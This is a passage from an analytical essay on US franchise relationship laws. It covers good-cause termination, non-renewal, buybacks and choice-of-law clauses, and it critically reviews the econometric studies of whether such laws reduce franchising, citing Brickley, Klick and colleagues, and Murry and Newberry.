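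The exemptions for harm to the brand are easier to interpret broadly. In California, a franchisor can terminate immediately for conduct that reflects "materially and unfavorably" on the business. 7-Eleven's contracts allowed immediate termination when, in the company's "sole opinion", the conduct had a material adverse effect on its reputation. A franchisee argued that this clause broke California law, but in *Dhillon v. 7-Eleven* (2025) a federal court read the clause as a whole and disagreed. The franchisor presumably still has to convince a court that the conduct meets the statute's test, because the right to cure would protect very little if the franchisor's opinion were enough by itself.

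In Minnesota, a franchisor must give a franchisee at least 24 hours' written notice to cure a default that materially impairs the franchisor's goodwill, instead of the usual 60 days. This may explain how Hilton could drop the Hampton Inn in Lakeville so quickly after the hotel refused rooms to immigration officers. The 24-hour rule could have applied if Hilton gave written notice when the problem first came up.

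### How courts judge operating standards

Statutes do not define how clean a restaurant must be, so courts have to decide whether a lapse was serious enough to justify termination. In *Dayan v. McDonald's* (1984), an Illinois court had to decide this for restaurants in Paris, where Raymond Dayan held exclusive rights to develop McDonald's at an unusually low royalty. The company sought to end the arrangement because his restaurants fell well short of its standards of quality, service and cleanliness. Dayan said its real motive was to regain the valuable Paris market.

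The appeals court relied on the general duty of good faith in contracts, which it read as requiring good cause for termination. It upheld the trial judge's finding that the state of the restaurants provided good cause, so McDonald's could terminate even if it also stood to gain from regaining the Paris market. The ruling makes sense for breaches as serious as Dayan's but is more worrying for minor ones.

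Judges disagreed about a similar problem in *Original Great American Chocolate Chip Cookie Co. v. River Valley Cookies* (1992), a federal appeal under Illinois law. The franchisor had terminated a couple's cookie shop franchise for breaches that included late payments and badly baked cookies. The trial judge ordered the company to restore the franchise until trial. Richard Posner, writing for the majority, overturned that order and held that the breaches gave the company good cause to terminate.

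Posner argued that courts cannot help franchisees as a group by being lenient with those who break their contracts, because franchisors will expect the extra cost and charge it to later franchisees, including honest ones. He accepted that the duty of good faith stops a franchisor from exploiting a gap in the contract once the franchisee has invested. But he did not consider it exploitation to enforce the contract against franchisees who had repeatedly broken it.

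Richard Cudahy dissented and would have let the order stand. There are good arguments on his side. A trial judge who has heard the witnesses is better placed to decide whether the lapses were serious. By passing a law that restricted termination, the Illinois legislature had already decided that contracts alone did not protect franchisees well enough. Posner's point about costs may be correct, but it is a better argument for repealing such a law than for reading it narrowly. The majority had a stronger argument in the statute's exemption for repeated breaches.

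Hawaii, Minnesota, Nebraska, New Jersey and Washington also prohibit unreasonable standards, whether or not the franchisor tries to terminate the franchise. In Washington, the franchisor must prove that a challenged standard is reasonable and necessary. New Jersey's courts have been demanding of franchisees. In *SAT Agiyar v. 7-Eleven* (2026), 7-Eleven penalised a store in Princeton for not opening 24 hours a day, although local law prohibited those hours. The appeals court still sided with 7-Eleven. The franchisee had broken a separate requirement to keep a minimum net worth, which gave the company a defence, and had turned down a temporary waiver of the penalty because it wanted a permanent one.

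In Wisconsin and Arkansas, a franchisor cannot rely on a breach to end a franchise if it enforces the requirement more strictly against that franchisee than against others in a similar position. This lets the franchisee raise the franchisor's motive indirectly.

### Non-renewal

States also differ on when a franchisor can let a contract lapse. Under the Iowa Code's *Nonrenewal of a franchise* (2016), the franchisor must give six months' notice and must also have good cause, agree with the franchisee not to renew, or withdraw completely from the local market. Good cause again means a legitimate business reason. The 2000 act keeps these rules for newer contracts and lets the franchisor require the franchisee to accept its current terms and fees on renewal.

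New Jersey comes closest to giving a franchisee a permanent right. In *Scion Hotels v. Holiday Hospitality* (2025), a federal appeals court held that the franchisor could not enforce a contract clause ruling out any right of renewal, because state law requires good cause for non-renewal and defines it as the franchisee's failure to comply substantially with the franchise's requirements. The court sent the case back because the parties still disputed whether the hotel had complied. A hotel owner in New Jersey who follows the manual can expect to stay in the chain long after the agreed term.

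Illinois does not require a reason, but the franchisor must give six months' notice. It must compensate the franchisee if it gives less notice, or if a non-compete clause stops her from running a similar business in the same area under another name. In California, the franchisor must give 180 days' notice and meet at least one further condition. For example, it can let the franchisee sell the business during that time to a buyer who meets its requirements.

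Hawaii and Washington can require a franchisor that refuses renewal to pay the franchisee for lost goodwill. In Hawaii, this applies when the franchisor refuses so that it can run the outlet itself. In Washington, the franchisor can avoid paying by giving a year's notice and agreeing in writing not to enforce the non-compete clause. Those terms help a franchisee who can keep operating under a new name, but they help less if the franchisor owns the building.

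### Buying back equipment and stock

Seven states require the franchisor to buy back some of a terminated franchisee's stock or equipment. Hawaii, Rhode Island, Washington and Wisconsin require this after any termination, generally if the franchisee chooses it. Rhode Island and Wisconsin cover only branded stock bought from the franchisor for resale. Arkansas requires a buyback only if the franchisor lacked good cause.

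Even when the termination is lawful, California requires the franchisor to buy back stock, equipment and fittings that the owner bought from it or its approved suppliers, at the price paid less depreciation. This can be expensive. If the owner who spent $600,000 fitting out her restaurant bought everything from approved suppliers and lost the franchise after five years, the franchisor would owe her $400,000, assuming the fittings lose value evenly over 15 years, while other buyers would pay only $100,000.

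The repurchase rule does not require the franchisor to pay a terminated franchisee if it lets her keep control of the premises. A restaurant owner who rents from the franchisor would therefore usually benefit from the rule, but a hotel owner who keeps the hotel would not. The rule makes it less profitable for a franchisor to seize a restaurant from a good franchisee. It also reduces what a bad franchisee loses by being terminated, so she has less reason to follow the manual.

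Under Iowa's older law, set out in the Iowa Code's *Repurchase of assets* (2016), a franchisor cannot stop a former franchisee from running another lawful business unless that business relies on a substantially similar marketing programme. The franchisor can avoid this limit by offering to buy the franchisee's assets at their fair value as a going concern, excluding goodwill that comes from the trademark.

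### What a franchisee can win

Franchisees in most of these states can sue for damages, and often for an order that keeps the franchise open. California's 2016 changes increased what they can recover. A franchisor that unlawfully terminates or refuses to renew owes the fair market value of the business and its assets, along with any other damages. Franchisors therefore have less reason to seize a profitable restaurant, because they would have to pay what it is worth.

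A court order that keeps the franchise open is more useful than damages to an owner who wants to stay in business, but it is harder to get. Wisconsin makes it somewhat easier by treating a violation of its dealership law as irreparable harm, so the dealer does not have to prove that money would be inadequate.

Michigan's law prohibits contract terms that allow termination without good cause, but a franchisee may not be able to sue over one. In a 2024 case, *Benjamin Franklin Franchising v. David Michael Plumbing*, a federal court dismissed a franchisee's claim for this reason, following a 1997 Michigan appeals court ruling. A franchisee can probably still argue in her defence that the prohibited term is void. She would have less protection than a franchisee in New Jersey, who can sue for damages and an injunction.

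### Petrol stations and car dealers

Congress has passed termination laws for two trades. Under the Petroleum Marketing Practices Act of 1978, an oil company can terminate or refuse to renew a petrol station's franchise only for reasons set out in the act, and normally has to give 90 days' notice. One such reason is breach of a reasonable and materially significant requirement. The owner can sue in federal court and get a temporary order to stay open more easily than in an ordinary lawsuit. The act overrides state rules on the same subject that differ from its own, and Iowa's franchise laws exclude the contracts it covers.

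The federal Automobile Dealers' Day in Court Act of 1956 lets a car dealer sue a manufacturer that fails to act in good faith when it terminates or refuses to renew a franchise, but the dealer generally has to show coercion or intimidation. The act doesn't list permitted reasons for termination or require notice or a chance to fix violations. Most of a dealer's protection comes from state laws written specifically for the car trade, which counts of general franchise laws leave out.

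### Recent changes and bills

Legislators have continued to add restrictions, although many bills fail. Arkansas amended its law in 2023 to impose a duty of good faith and allow termination only for material cause. More than 100 franchised brands opposed the original bill, which lawmakers amended before passing it by a wide margin. A California law that took effect in 2023 lets a franchisor deduct a terminated franchisee's alleged debts from the money it owes her only if she agrees to the amount or a final ruling has settled it.

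In 2025, the Virginia Senate voted unanimously to stop franchisors from preventing former franchisees from opening a competing business, but a House committee killed the bill. New Mexico's Senate Bill 439, which would have introduced a good-cause rule modelled on Indiana's law, had not passed when the International Franchise Association published its chart in May 2026. Bills proposed in Arizona had not produced a general franchise law by then either. A bill in Congress would let franchisees sue over violations of the FTC's disclosure rule, but it would not require franchisors to have a reason for termination.

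A New Jersey hotel bill went further than most by addressing the operations manual directly. It would have prohibited a hotel franchisor from changing material terms of the contract by revising the manual, and from requiring investments over $25,000 more than once in five years. The Assembly passed it, but it stalled in the Senate. The franchise association argued that it undermined the standards franchising depends on. The hotel chains had a reasonable complaint, but the bill would have made it harder for them to drive out a good owner with expensive new standards.

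## Do limits on termination reduce franchising?

About a third of US states require a franchisor to show good cause before ending a franchise, while the rest mostly leave termination to the contract. Economists have compared the two groups to test whether the laws discourage franchising. They generally find fewer franchised outlets where the laws apply, but most of their studies compare states that differ in many other ways.

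### Why it matters whether customers come back

If a good-cause law protects owners who neglect their restaurants, franchisors will franchise less. But according to Klick and colleagues, Brickley and colleagues recognized that franchising could also fall because a law stopped franchisors from seizing good restaurants. If buyers underestimate the risk of a takeover, they will pay more for a franchise than it is worth to them, and the franchisor will sell more franchises than if buyers understood the risk. A law that prevents takeovers reduces the franchisor's profit on each sale, so the franchisor sells fewer.

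To tell the two explanations apart, Brickley and colleagues compared industries whose customers rarely return with industries that depend on regulars. According to *Good-Cause Statutes Revisited* (Ayal and Benoliel, 2015), the usual reasoning is that franchisees gain most from free-riding where customers are passing through, as at the motorway restaurant. A law that weakens the threat of termination should therefore do the most harm in those industries.

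Brickley and colleagues classified restaurants, hotels and car rental as industries with transient customers. They saw no reason for franchisors to seize outlets more often in those industries than in others, so if the laws reduced franchising more there, free-riding was the likelier explanation.

The assumption about takeovers is open to doubt. A franchisor that takes over a motorway restaurant keeps nearly all its customers, because they came for the brand. In a small town, some customers come because of the owner and may stop when she leaves. Takeovers would then be most profitable where customers are transient, so a law preventing them would have its largest effect there. The classification is also crude, since many people eat at the same burger restaurant every week.

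### The franchised share

Brickley and colleagues estimate that, in the transient industries, the share of outlets run by franchisees was 2 to 5 per cent lower in states with termination laws. If franchisees would otherwise run 800 of a chain's 1,000 outlets in a state, a proportional fall of that size would leave them with 760 to 784. The effect was smaller in the other industries, as the free-riding explanation predicts.

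The study compares states with each other rather than comparing each state before and after it passed a law. Most of the laws date from the 1970s, while the Department of Commerce figures behind the early research cover 1979 to 1986. Other differences between states could bias the estimate in either direction. Franchisees lobby for these laws, so states with many franchisees may be more likely to pass them, which would make the comparison understate any harm the laws do. If chains already ran more of their own hotels in the states that passed laws, perhaps because those states had bigger cities, the comparison would overstate the harm.

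Klick and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using employment figures for 1969 to 2000, when most of the laws took effect. They compared changes in the share of a state's workforce employed in four heavily franchised industries (car dealers and service stations, restaurants and bars, hotels, and car repair and parking) with changes in four industries that pay similar wages but franchise little, such as clothing manufacture and building. After a termination law, the heavily franchised industries' share of employment fell by about 4 per cent compared with the others. The share fell by about a further 2 per cent in restaurants and hotels, which they class as having few repeat customers.

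Only the extra 2 per cent fall tests the free-riding explanation, and that result is fragile. Figures from one state in successive years tend to move together, so thirty years of data from Ohio give much less information than thirty independent observations. When Klick and colleagues allowed for this, the extra fall was no longer statistically significant. The industries with repeat customers are also a poor comparison because they consist largely of car dealers and petrol stations, which have their own termination laws. A general franchise law would probably affect them less than it affects restaurants even if their customers never came back.

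Employment is also an indirect measure of franchising. If a chain closes a restaurant and an independent diner hires its staff, franchising has shrunk but restaurant employment hasn't.

### What investors thought of California's law

Brickley and colleagues also found that shares in franchise companies operating in California fell by an average of 6.4 per cent around the time the state introduced its original termination law, which it tightened in 2016.

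A fall in share prices shows that investors expected the companies to earn less, but it doesn't show why. Suppose a chain worth $500 million loses $32 million, or 6.4 per cent, of its value. If the law lets bad owners neglect their restaurants for longer, much of that is a real loss, because customers stay away and the franchisor has to hire more inspectors. If the franchisor had been planning to take over thriving restaurants and now can't, the $32 million stays with their owners. The share price would fall by the same amount in both cases.

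Brickley and colleagues accept that the fall could reflect both lost efficiency and a transfer from franchisors to some existing franchisees. An owner who signed before the law changed, under a contract that made termination easy, presumably paid less because of that risk. The law then gave her more security at no extra charge, while the next buyer would probably have to pay for it. Brickley and colleagues also thought the politics around the passage of such laws suggested that some franchisees expected to benefit.

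The fall seems too large to reflect losses in California alone. If a chain had a tenth of its value in California, the law would have had to remove nearly two-thirds of that value to cut the whole by 6.4 per cent. Investors may have expected other states to copy California, or other bad news may have reached the market at about the same time. The result is better evidence that investors disliked the law than of how much harm it did.

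### The right to cure

Most early researchers ignored the differences between termination laws, although Indiana lets a contract waive notice and Wisconsin requires 60 days to cure. Beales and Muris (1995), in *The foundations of franchise regulation*, separated the laws by their provisions and examined how each affected whether chains franchised outlets or ran them directly. According to Klick and colleagues, Beales and Muris too found that franchising fell most in industries where customers rarely return. They also found that the falls were concentrated in states that gave franchisees a right to cure, where franchising fell in industries with repeat customers as well.

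This fits the earlier example, in which a right to cure let an owner profit from a first offence even though the franchisor had caught her. A law requiring only good cause for termination wouldn't have helped her much, since a dirty restaurant is good cause. It is less clear why a right to cure should matter much to owners with regular customers, who lose money by cutting back on cleaning. They may still gain by neglecting duties that benefit the chain more than the outlet, such as buying from approved suppliers or paying for advertising.

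One problem with this explanation is that most franchise contracts already allow time to cure an ordinary breach, so a statutory right to cure may change little for a first offence. It changes more when the statutory period is longer than the contract's, or when a state such as Rhode Island lets an owner cure several times a year.

Only slightly more than half of the states with termination laws require a chance to cure, so the comparison rests on perhaps ten states. Those states may have stricter laws in other respects, or their courts may be less friendly to franchisors. Klick and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their employment figures and found a further fall where the law required a chance to cure. The fall was statistically significant by their simpler method, but not once they allowed for correlation between observations from the same state.

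### Five fast-food chains in 2012

Murry and Newberry (2021), in *Franchise Contract Regulations and Local Market Structure*, asked whether the laws reduce the total number of outlets, not just the franchised share. Their theory is about finding good owners, while Brickley and colleagues focused on controlling owners' behavior.

In their model, a chain decides how many outlets to open in an area, and each outlet operates for two contract terms. Some owners are good at the job and some are weak, but the chain can't tell which until the first term ends. Without a termination law, it then replaces every weak owner at no cost with a new one, who may also be weak. With a law, it has to keep the owners it first chose.

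Suppose half of all owners are good, and a chain plans to keep an outlet open for two contract periods. A good owner sells $10 million of food per period and a weak one $8 million, so a 5 per cent royalty earns the chain $500,000 from a good owner and $400,000 from a weak one. If a law prevents the chain from replacing a weak owner after the first period, it can expect $450,000 in each period, or $900,000 in total. Without the law, the outlet has a weak owner in the second period only if both the first owner and the replacement are weak, a one-in-four chance. The chain can then expect $450,000 in the first period and $475,000 in the second, or $925,000 in total. If the outlet costs the chain $910,000 to support over the two periods, it is worth opening only in a state without the law.

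The general formula for the $25,000 difference is γφ(1 − φ)(H − L), where γ is the royalty rate, φ is the proportion of good owners, and H and L are the sales an outlet adds under a good owner and a weak one, minus the sales it takes from the chain's other outlets. The power to replace owners is worth most when half of them are good. If nine in ten are good, it is worth only $9,000 in the example, because the chain rarely needs it.

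The model leaves out the abuse that the laws are meant to prevent. In the model, the chain has no reason to remove a good owner, because the royalty is fixed and the chain can't run the outlet itself, so a law can only do harm. Real laws also allow a franchisor to remove an owner bad enough to give good cause. The chain replaces owners between contracts, so the model is closer to non-renewal than to termination. Several states, including Illinois, require good cause only for termination, yet the study treats them like New Jersey, which requires it for both.

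To test the prediction, Murry and Newberry collected the addresses of nearly all the US outlets of McDonald's, Subway, Burger King, Wendy's and Taco Bell in late 2012 or early 2013. They used disclosure documents filed in Minnesota to identify which outlets were franchised. They then compared about 3,100 counties, a third of them in the 16 states they counted as having good-cause laws. Ayal and Benoliel count 17 because they include Hawaii, which makes little difference to a study of counties. Murry and Newberry adjusted for population, income, fast-food wages, land area, distance from the chain's headquarters, access to business finance, and whether an interstate highway runs through the county.

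If a law makes Burger King open fewer restaurants, McDonald's may find the area more attractive and open more, which hides part of the law's effect. Murry and Newberry therefore had to allow for the number of rival outlets. A county that suits one chain for some unrecorded reason probably suits the others too, so instead of using the actual number of rivals, they predicted it from the distance to the nearest rival's headquarters, since chains open fewer outlets far from their headquarters.

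The table gives their estimates for an average chain, with the margin of error (at 95 per cent confidence) that their standard errors imply.

| Comparison | Fewer franchised outlets | Fewer outlets of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Counties, ignoring rival chains | 5.9% (± 2.5) | 6.2% (± 2.7) |
| Counties, allowing for rival chains | 9.1% (± 6.3) | 8.1% (± 5.1) |
| Whole states, ignoring rival chains | 8.3% (± 11.2) | 5.0% (± 10.8) |

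Murry and Newberry prefer the second row, where franchised outlets fall slightly more than total outlets. This suggests that chains replace a few of the missing franchises with company-owned restaurants. But the difference is not statistically significant, and Subway franchised all its outlets.

They also estimated how many outlets of the five chains a county can support, using only counties with fewer than 50,000 people. A termination law had about the same effect as removing 5 per cent of the population. When they simulated adopting a law in the 1,443 small counties without one, outlets per 10,000 people fell from 2.08 to 1.98, or by 4.8 per cent. Simulating repeal in the 708 small counties that had a law raised the figure by 4.6 per cent.

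Among counties of 15,000 people, a fall of 0.1 outlets per 10,000 people amounts to one fewer restaurant for every seven counties. The number of counties with plenty of competition fell by a more dramatic 40 per cent, from 171 to 102, but a county just above the fixed threshold for that category can drop out after a very small change. The number with little competition rose by 11 per cent, from 226 to 252.

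### How reliable are the county estimates?

The margins of error in the first two rows of the table are probably too small. Murry and Newberry calculated them by treating each county as a separate piece of evidence, but legislatures pass these laws for whole states. If Iowans happened to eat less fast food than their incomes and wages would suggest, all 99 of Iowa's counties might have fewer outlets, and the method would count one fact about Iowa many times. Texas alone contributes 254 of the roughly 2,100 counties without a law. Researchers usually group the errors by state because the law varies by state.

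The third row of the table comes closer to this, with one observation for each chain in each state, and neither of its estimates is statistically significant. Even these estimates are probably less precise than they appear, since the five chains in a state share the same local conditions. Murry and Newberry reply that county figures let them account for differences within a state that a state average hides. This is an advantage and may make the county estimates more accurate, but the number of states with a law is still 16.

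The estimates also depend heavily on the adjustments. Before any adjustment, the average chain had 0.41 outlets per 10,000 people in counties with a law and 0.42 in counties without one, a gap of about 2 per cent. The median county with a law had more outlets per head than the median county without one. Adjusting for population and income is reasonable, but the 8 per cent then comes mostly from a statistical model of where restaurants would be expected. The adjustment for rivals is the least reliable, because distance to the nearest rival's headquarters predicts the number of rivals only weakly, and the estimated effect of rivals on a chain isn't statistically significant.

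Like Brickley and colleagues, Murry and Newberry compare states at a single point in time, about forty years after the first laws. They had only one year of addresses and knew of no recent changes in the law to study. Their estimates are similar in size to some from the 1990s, when Iowa and Washington, D.C., changed their laws. But Klick, Kobayashi and Ribstein, in *The Effect of Contract Regulation on Franchising*, found a large effect in Iowa and little in Washington, D.C.

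The evidence that termination laws reduce franchising is stronger than the evidence on how much they reduce it. Studies covering different decades and using different measures, including outlets, employment and share prices, all suggest that these laws make franchising less attractive to franchisors. But the studies largely compare the same small group of states, so anything else those states have in common could bias all the results in the same direction.

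### Would fewer restaurants be a bad thing?

Murry and Newberry suspect that the laws partly serve existing franchisees at the public's expense. An owner with a secure contract and fewer competitors can charge more, and customers have to drive further. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable because franchisee associations lobby for the laws, but the study has no data on prices or profits.

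Not every additional restaurant is worth having. Suppose a new one would earn its owner $30,000 a year and the franchisor $10,000, and save customers $15,000 worth of driving. If it also took $70,000 in profit from nearby restaurants, the overall loss would be $15,000 a year. The owner and the franchisor would still want to open it because other people would bear the loss. A law that discouraged them from opening it would prevent that loss, even if that wasn't the law's purpose.

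Some of the missing outlets might also have been bad bargains for their buyers. If buyers underestimate the risk of a takeover, a franchisor can sell them franchises in poor locations that better-informed buyers would refuse. Klick and colleagues accept this reasoning for disclosure laws, which they say could reduce the number of outlets efficiently. They reject it for termination laws because they expect a franchisor to seize only its most profitable outlets, which would stay open under any owner. That is true of the seized outlets, but a franchisor may open doubtful outlets because it hopes to seize the best ones.

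Counting outlets also doesn't measure whether the remaining ones improve. The owner in the earlier example refused to spend $100,000 on a refurbishment because she expected to lose the restaurant in three years. If a law made her position secure and she refurbished, her customers might prefer having a better restaurant in their town, even if the county had one fewer. Murry and Newberry acknowledge that the laws might encourage owners to invest more or attract better people to franchising, and that their data can't show whether either happens.

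Even so, a fall in the number of franchises counts against the laws. If protection from termination were worth more to franchisees than it cost franchisors, a franchisor could offer it in the contract for a higher fee, and both would be better off. A law requiring what they would have agreed to anyway shouldn't reduce the number of franchises, so if the number falls, the law probably costs the two sides together more than it gives them. This argument is strongest for future franchisees who understand what they are buying. It applies less to owners who had already signed contracts and fitted out their restaurants when the law passed, because they could no longer bargain for protection.

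## Does a limit on termination still bind if the contract can choose another state's law?

The franchisor writes the contract, so it can try to avoid a state's termination law by choosing another state's law to govern disputes. Comparisons between states usually overlook this and assume that a termination law protects every franchisee in the state that passed it. Suppose a franchisor in Florida, which has no general relationship law, signs up a restaurant owner in Duluth, Minnesota, where the law requires good cause for termination and usually gives her 60 days to cure. If the contract chooses Florida law and the court accepts this, she has little protection beyond what the contract gives her.

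### How a contract can avoid a state's law

The most direct way around a termination limit is a waiver, in which the franchisee agrees to give up her rights under the statute. Most relationship laws make these waivers void, because a law meant to protect franchisees from one-sided contracts would do little if a contract could override it. In their 2006 working paper, Klick and colleagues list no provision against waivers for Delaware, Mississippi, Missouri or Washington, D.C., which had a termination law from 1989 to 1998.

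A choice-of-law clause, which names the state whose law will govern disputes, can have the same effect without mentioning the statute. Courts often use a test from the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, an influential summary of how courts choose between states' laws, to decide whether to honour the clause. Under that test, a court can reject the clause if the chosen state has no substantial relationship to the parties or the deal and they had no other reasonable basis for choosing it. A court can also reject the clause if the chosen law would violate a fundamental policy of a state that has a materially greater interest in the dispute and whose law would otherwise apply.

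The owner in Duluth would argue that requiring good cause is a fundamental policy of Minnesota, and that a restaurant in Duluth matters more to Minnesota than to Florida. The franchisor would reply that it runs the chain from Florida and needs one set of rules for all its franchisees. Both arguments are reasonable, so the outcome depends a lot on the judge.

A choice-of-forum clause names the court that will hear the dispute. Most courts enforce these clauses more readily than choice-of-law clauses, because a judge who sends a case elsewhere does not have to reject her own state's law or apply an unfamiliar one. The franchisor benefits if a Florida judge is more willing than a Minnesota judge to apply Florida law to a restaurant in Duluth. The Florida judge could still decide that Minnesota law applies, so a franchisor has good reason to want a choice-of-law clause as well.

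### What the courts decided

In *Burger King v. Rudzewicz* (1985), a Michigan franchisee objected to being sued in Florida, where Burger King had its headquarters. The Supreme Court held that he had enough ties to Florida for a court there to hear the case, partly because his contract provided for Florida law. The ruling settled where Burger King could sue, not whose franchise law applied. Klick and colleagues go further, concluding from it that Michigan's franchise law, which required cause and 30 days to cure, did not govern the relationship. An owner who has to fight the case in Florida does, however, lose the chance to have a Michigan judge decide which state's franchise law applies.

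Four years later, in *Modern Computer Systems v. Modern Banking Systems* (1989), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, which includes Minnesota and Iowa, enforced a Minnesota franchisee's contract that chose Nebraska law. Minnesota's franchise act already made waivers void, but the court reasoned that the state strongly favoured honouring such choices. Nebraska also has a good-cause law, but it covers only franchises in Nebraska.

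The same gap left JRT, a Michigan franchisee of the frozen-yogurt chain TCBY, without protection in 1995. Its contract chose Arkansas law, and the Eighth Circuit upheld the clause and rejected JRT's claims under Michigan's statute. Arkansas has one of the stricter franchise laws, but it covers only franchisees with a place of business there. A franchisor based in a state that protects franchisees can therefore choose that state's law and leave its franchisees elsewhere unprotected.

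Franchisees did better in the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. In *Wright-Moore v. Ricoh* (1990), the contract between Ricoh and an Indiana franchisee specified New York law. Ricoh was incorporated in New York but had its main place of business in New Jersey. The court found no substantial relationship to New York and applied Indiana's statute. The Eighth Circuit was also inconsistent, applying Missouri's franchise law in 1991 to a contract that specified South Carolina's.

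A choice-of-law clause occasionally helps the franchisee. In 2010 a California appeals court let a terminated franchisee rely on Washington law, which its Canadian franchisor had chosen in the contract, because Washington law protected the franchisee better than California law did.

### How Minnesota and Iowa responded

Soon after *Modern Computer Systems*, Minnesota's legislature added the words "including any choice of law provision" to the section that made waivers void. In 1994, a year before it ruled against JRT, the Eighth Circuit enforced another TCBY contract that chose Arkansas law. The amendment did not help the Minnesota franchisee because it was not retroactive. An owner who signed a twenty-year contract in 1988 could have remained under another state's law until 2008.

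Minnesota's amendment did not mention forum clauses. Michigan and Illinois made forum clauses void in 1988, and California did so in 1994, but none explicitly voided choice-of-law clauses, so Michigan's amendment did not help JRT. Washington barred both kinds of clause in 1991, and Iowa did so in 1992. According to the International Franchise Association's *Basics Track Relationship Laws* (2026), relationship laws may override a contract's choice-of-law and venue terms.

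Iowa's 1992 act therefore combined a good-cause rule and a right to cure with a ban on every usual way of avoiding them. Klick and colleagues write that commentators uniformly regard it as the law least favourable to franchisors. If termination laws reduce franchising, the effect should show in Iowa.

### Outlets in Iowa after 1992

For their 2006 working paper, Klick and colleagues collected outlet counts for Burger King, Domino's Pizza, Dunkin' Donuts and KFC from disclosure documents filed in Maryland. They left out McDonald's because it did not disclose these figures until 1992. They measured each chain's outlets per head in each state from 1989 to 1995 and compared the change in Iowa after the law with the change in other states.

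This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any lasting difference between Iowa and the rest of the country. For example, the comparison is unaffected if Iowans have always eaten less fried chicken than Texans. Klick and colleagues also adjusted for income, education, the share of teenagers and the share of women who work. They included women's employment because some economists attribute part of the growth of fast food to women taking jobs outside the home.

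They worked in logarithms and read the results directly as percentages. This approximation is good only for small changes, so the table also gives the exact conversion.

| Outlets per head in Iowa, relative to other states | As Klick and colleagues report it | Exact conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Franchised | −37% | −31% |
| Company-run | +161% | +398% |
| All outlets | −24% | −21% |

The corrected figures are consistent with each other if very few of Iowa's outlets were company-run. Suppose the chains would have had 98 franchised outlets and two company-run ones without the law, but have 68 and ten with it. The number of company-run outlets rises fivefold, but the eight added outlets replace only some of the 30 lost franchises, so the total falls from 100 to 78. This fall matches the pattern described earlier for a law that mainly weakens control over franchisees.

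Klick and colleagues mention in a footnote that the number of franchises these chains had in Iowa grew, but more slowly than elsewhere. A fall of 31 per cent therefore does not mean that nearly a third of the restaurants closed. An average chain could grow in Iowa and still fall 31 per cent short only if it would otherwise have grown by more than 44 per cent. That is very fast for established chains over a few years, and it is more likely that one or two chains with few outlets in Iowa did badly. Each chain counts equally in the average, so a chain that shrank from six franchises to three would affect the result as much as Burger King losing half its restaurants.

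### How much one state can show

The company-run figure is the least reliable. Zero has no logarithm, so Klick and colleagues used 0.0001 where a chain had no company-run outlets in a state. They describe such cases as few, but Dunkin' Donuts averaged less than half a company-run outlet per state, so it must have had none in most states in most years.

Replacing zero with 0.0001 can turn one new restaurant into a huge percentage increase. Klick and colleagues do not state their unit for outlets per head, but suppose it was outlets per 100,000 people. Iowa had about 2.8 million people, so a chain that opened its first company-run restaurant there would go from 0.0001 to about 0.036, a 360-fold increase. Even if the other three chains changed nothing, the average of the four would more than quadruple. A single new restaurant could therefore produce most of the fivefold increase. The replacement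 affected only company-run outlets, so the falls in franchised and total outlets do not depend on it.

Those falls have a different weakness, because only one state changed its law. Anything else that happened to Iowa's restaurants after 1992, such as the floods of 1993, would count as an effect of the law. Klick and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing Iowa only with other Midwestern states, and found slightly larger falls of 37 per cent in franchises and 29 per cent in all outlets, after exact conversion. But the smaller comparison also produced some strange results, including an estimate that a 1 per cent rise in income per head would cut company-run outlets by about a fifth.

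All the Iowa results remain statistically significant when Klick and colleagues allow for correlation between observations from the same state, and the margins of error even get smaller. With a single treated state, that is a warning sign. The method estimates the law's effect by fitting Iowa's average change almost exactly, which leaves very little error in Iowa's own figures and makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

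A better test would be to pretend that each of the other states had passed a law in 1992 and measure the "effect" there. Iowa's fall would be unremarkable if eight or ten of them showed changes as large, but much more convincing as evidence of the law's effect if none did.

Even if Iowa's law reduced the number of outlets, the limit on termination may not have been the reason. The 1992 act also made franchisors liable for encroachment, which means opening an outlet close enough to an existing franchisee to take its customers. A chain that has to compensate existing owners will open fewer restaurants even if it can terminate at will. The act also gave franchisees some freedom to buy supplies from independent sources, which may have reduced what a franchisor earned from each outlet. Some franchisors threatened to boycott Iowa over the law, and a boycott meant to pressure legislators might have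 ended once they gave in. Klick and colleagues doubt that a boycott happened, since the chains they studied kept growing in Iowa.

Iowa's later amendments offer another test. The 1995 amendment put the burden of proving arbitrary treatment on the franchisee, and the 2000 act loosened the rules further for new contracts. If the 1992 law had deterred new outlets, some of them should have started to appear after these changes. Klick and colleagues treated the law as in force from 1992 onward and did not estimate a separate effect for the later years. They noted the 2000 change but described the new section as similar. Such a test would have problems too, because the 1995 amendment came in the last year of their main sample.

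### Washington, D.C., and the later versions of the study

D.C.'s termination law took effect in 1989, the first year of the outlet data, so only its repeal by Congress in 1998 can be used to estimate its effect. The working paper extended the data to 2001 and estimated one average effect for Iowa's and D.C.'s laws. Franchises fell by 28 per cent and all outlets by 18 per cent, after exact conversion to percentages. Klick and colleagues thought the falls were smaller than in Iowa alone because D.C.'s law, which did not bar waivers or choice-of-law clauses, was weaker.

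The combined estimate shows very little about D.C. because Klick and colleagues weighted each state by population, and Iowa's population was about five times D.C.'s. A large fall in Iowa would therefore keep the average negative even if the D.C. law had no effect.

In the 2012 journal version, Klick and colleagues analyzed Iowa and D.C. separately, using data on two national fast-food chains. They found a large negative effect on franchising in Iowa but little systematic effect in D.C. Murry and Newberry identify the chains as Burger King and Domino's. They add that the article also used McDonald's data for the D.C. repeal, and that those results generally showed no impact either.

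Choice-of-law clauses may not explain the whole difference between D.C. and Iowa, because the two also differed in other ways, such as D.C.'s lack of a rule on encroachment. A repeal may also work more slowly than a new law, because a franchisor can stop opening outlets at once but needs time to find sites and owners for new ones. The working paper treats D.C.'s law as only a restriction on termination, but the paper's appendix also lists a 60-day right to cure.

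Murry and Newberry read the 2012 article as showing that the law changes left Burger King with 8 per cent fewer franchises. The working paper's figure is 31 per cent, but that is an average over four chains, so both figures can be right. The other three chains would then have lost well over a third of their franchises on average. The "large" effect the article reports in Iowa may therefore be due more to Domino's than to Burger King, unless Klick and colleagues consider 8 per cent large.

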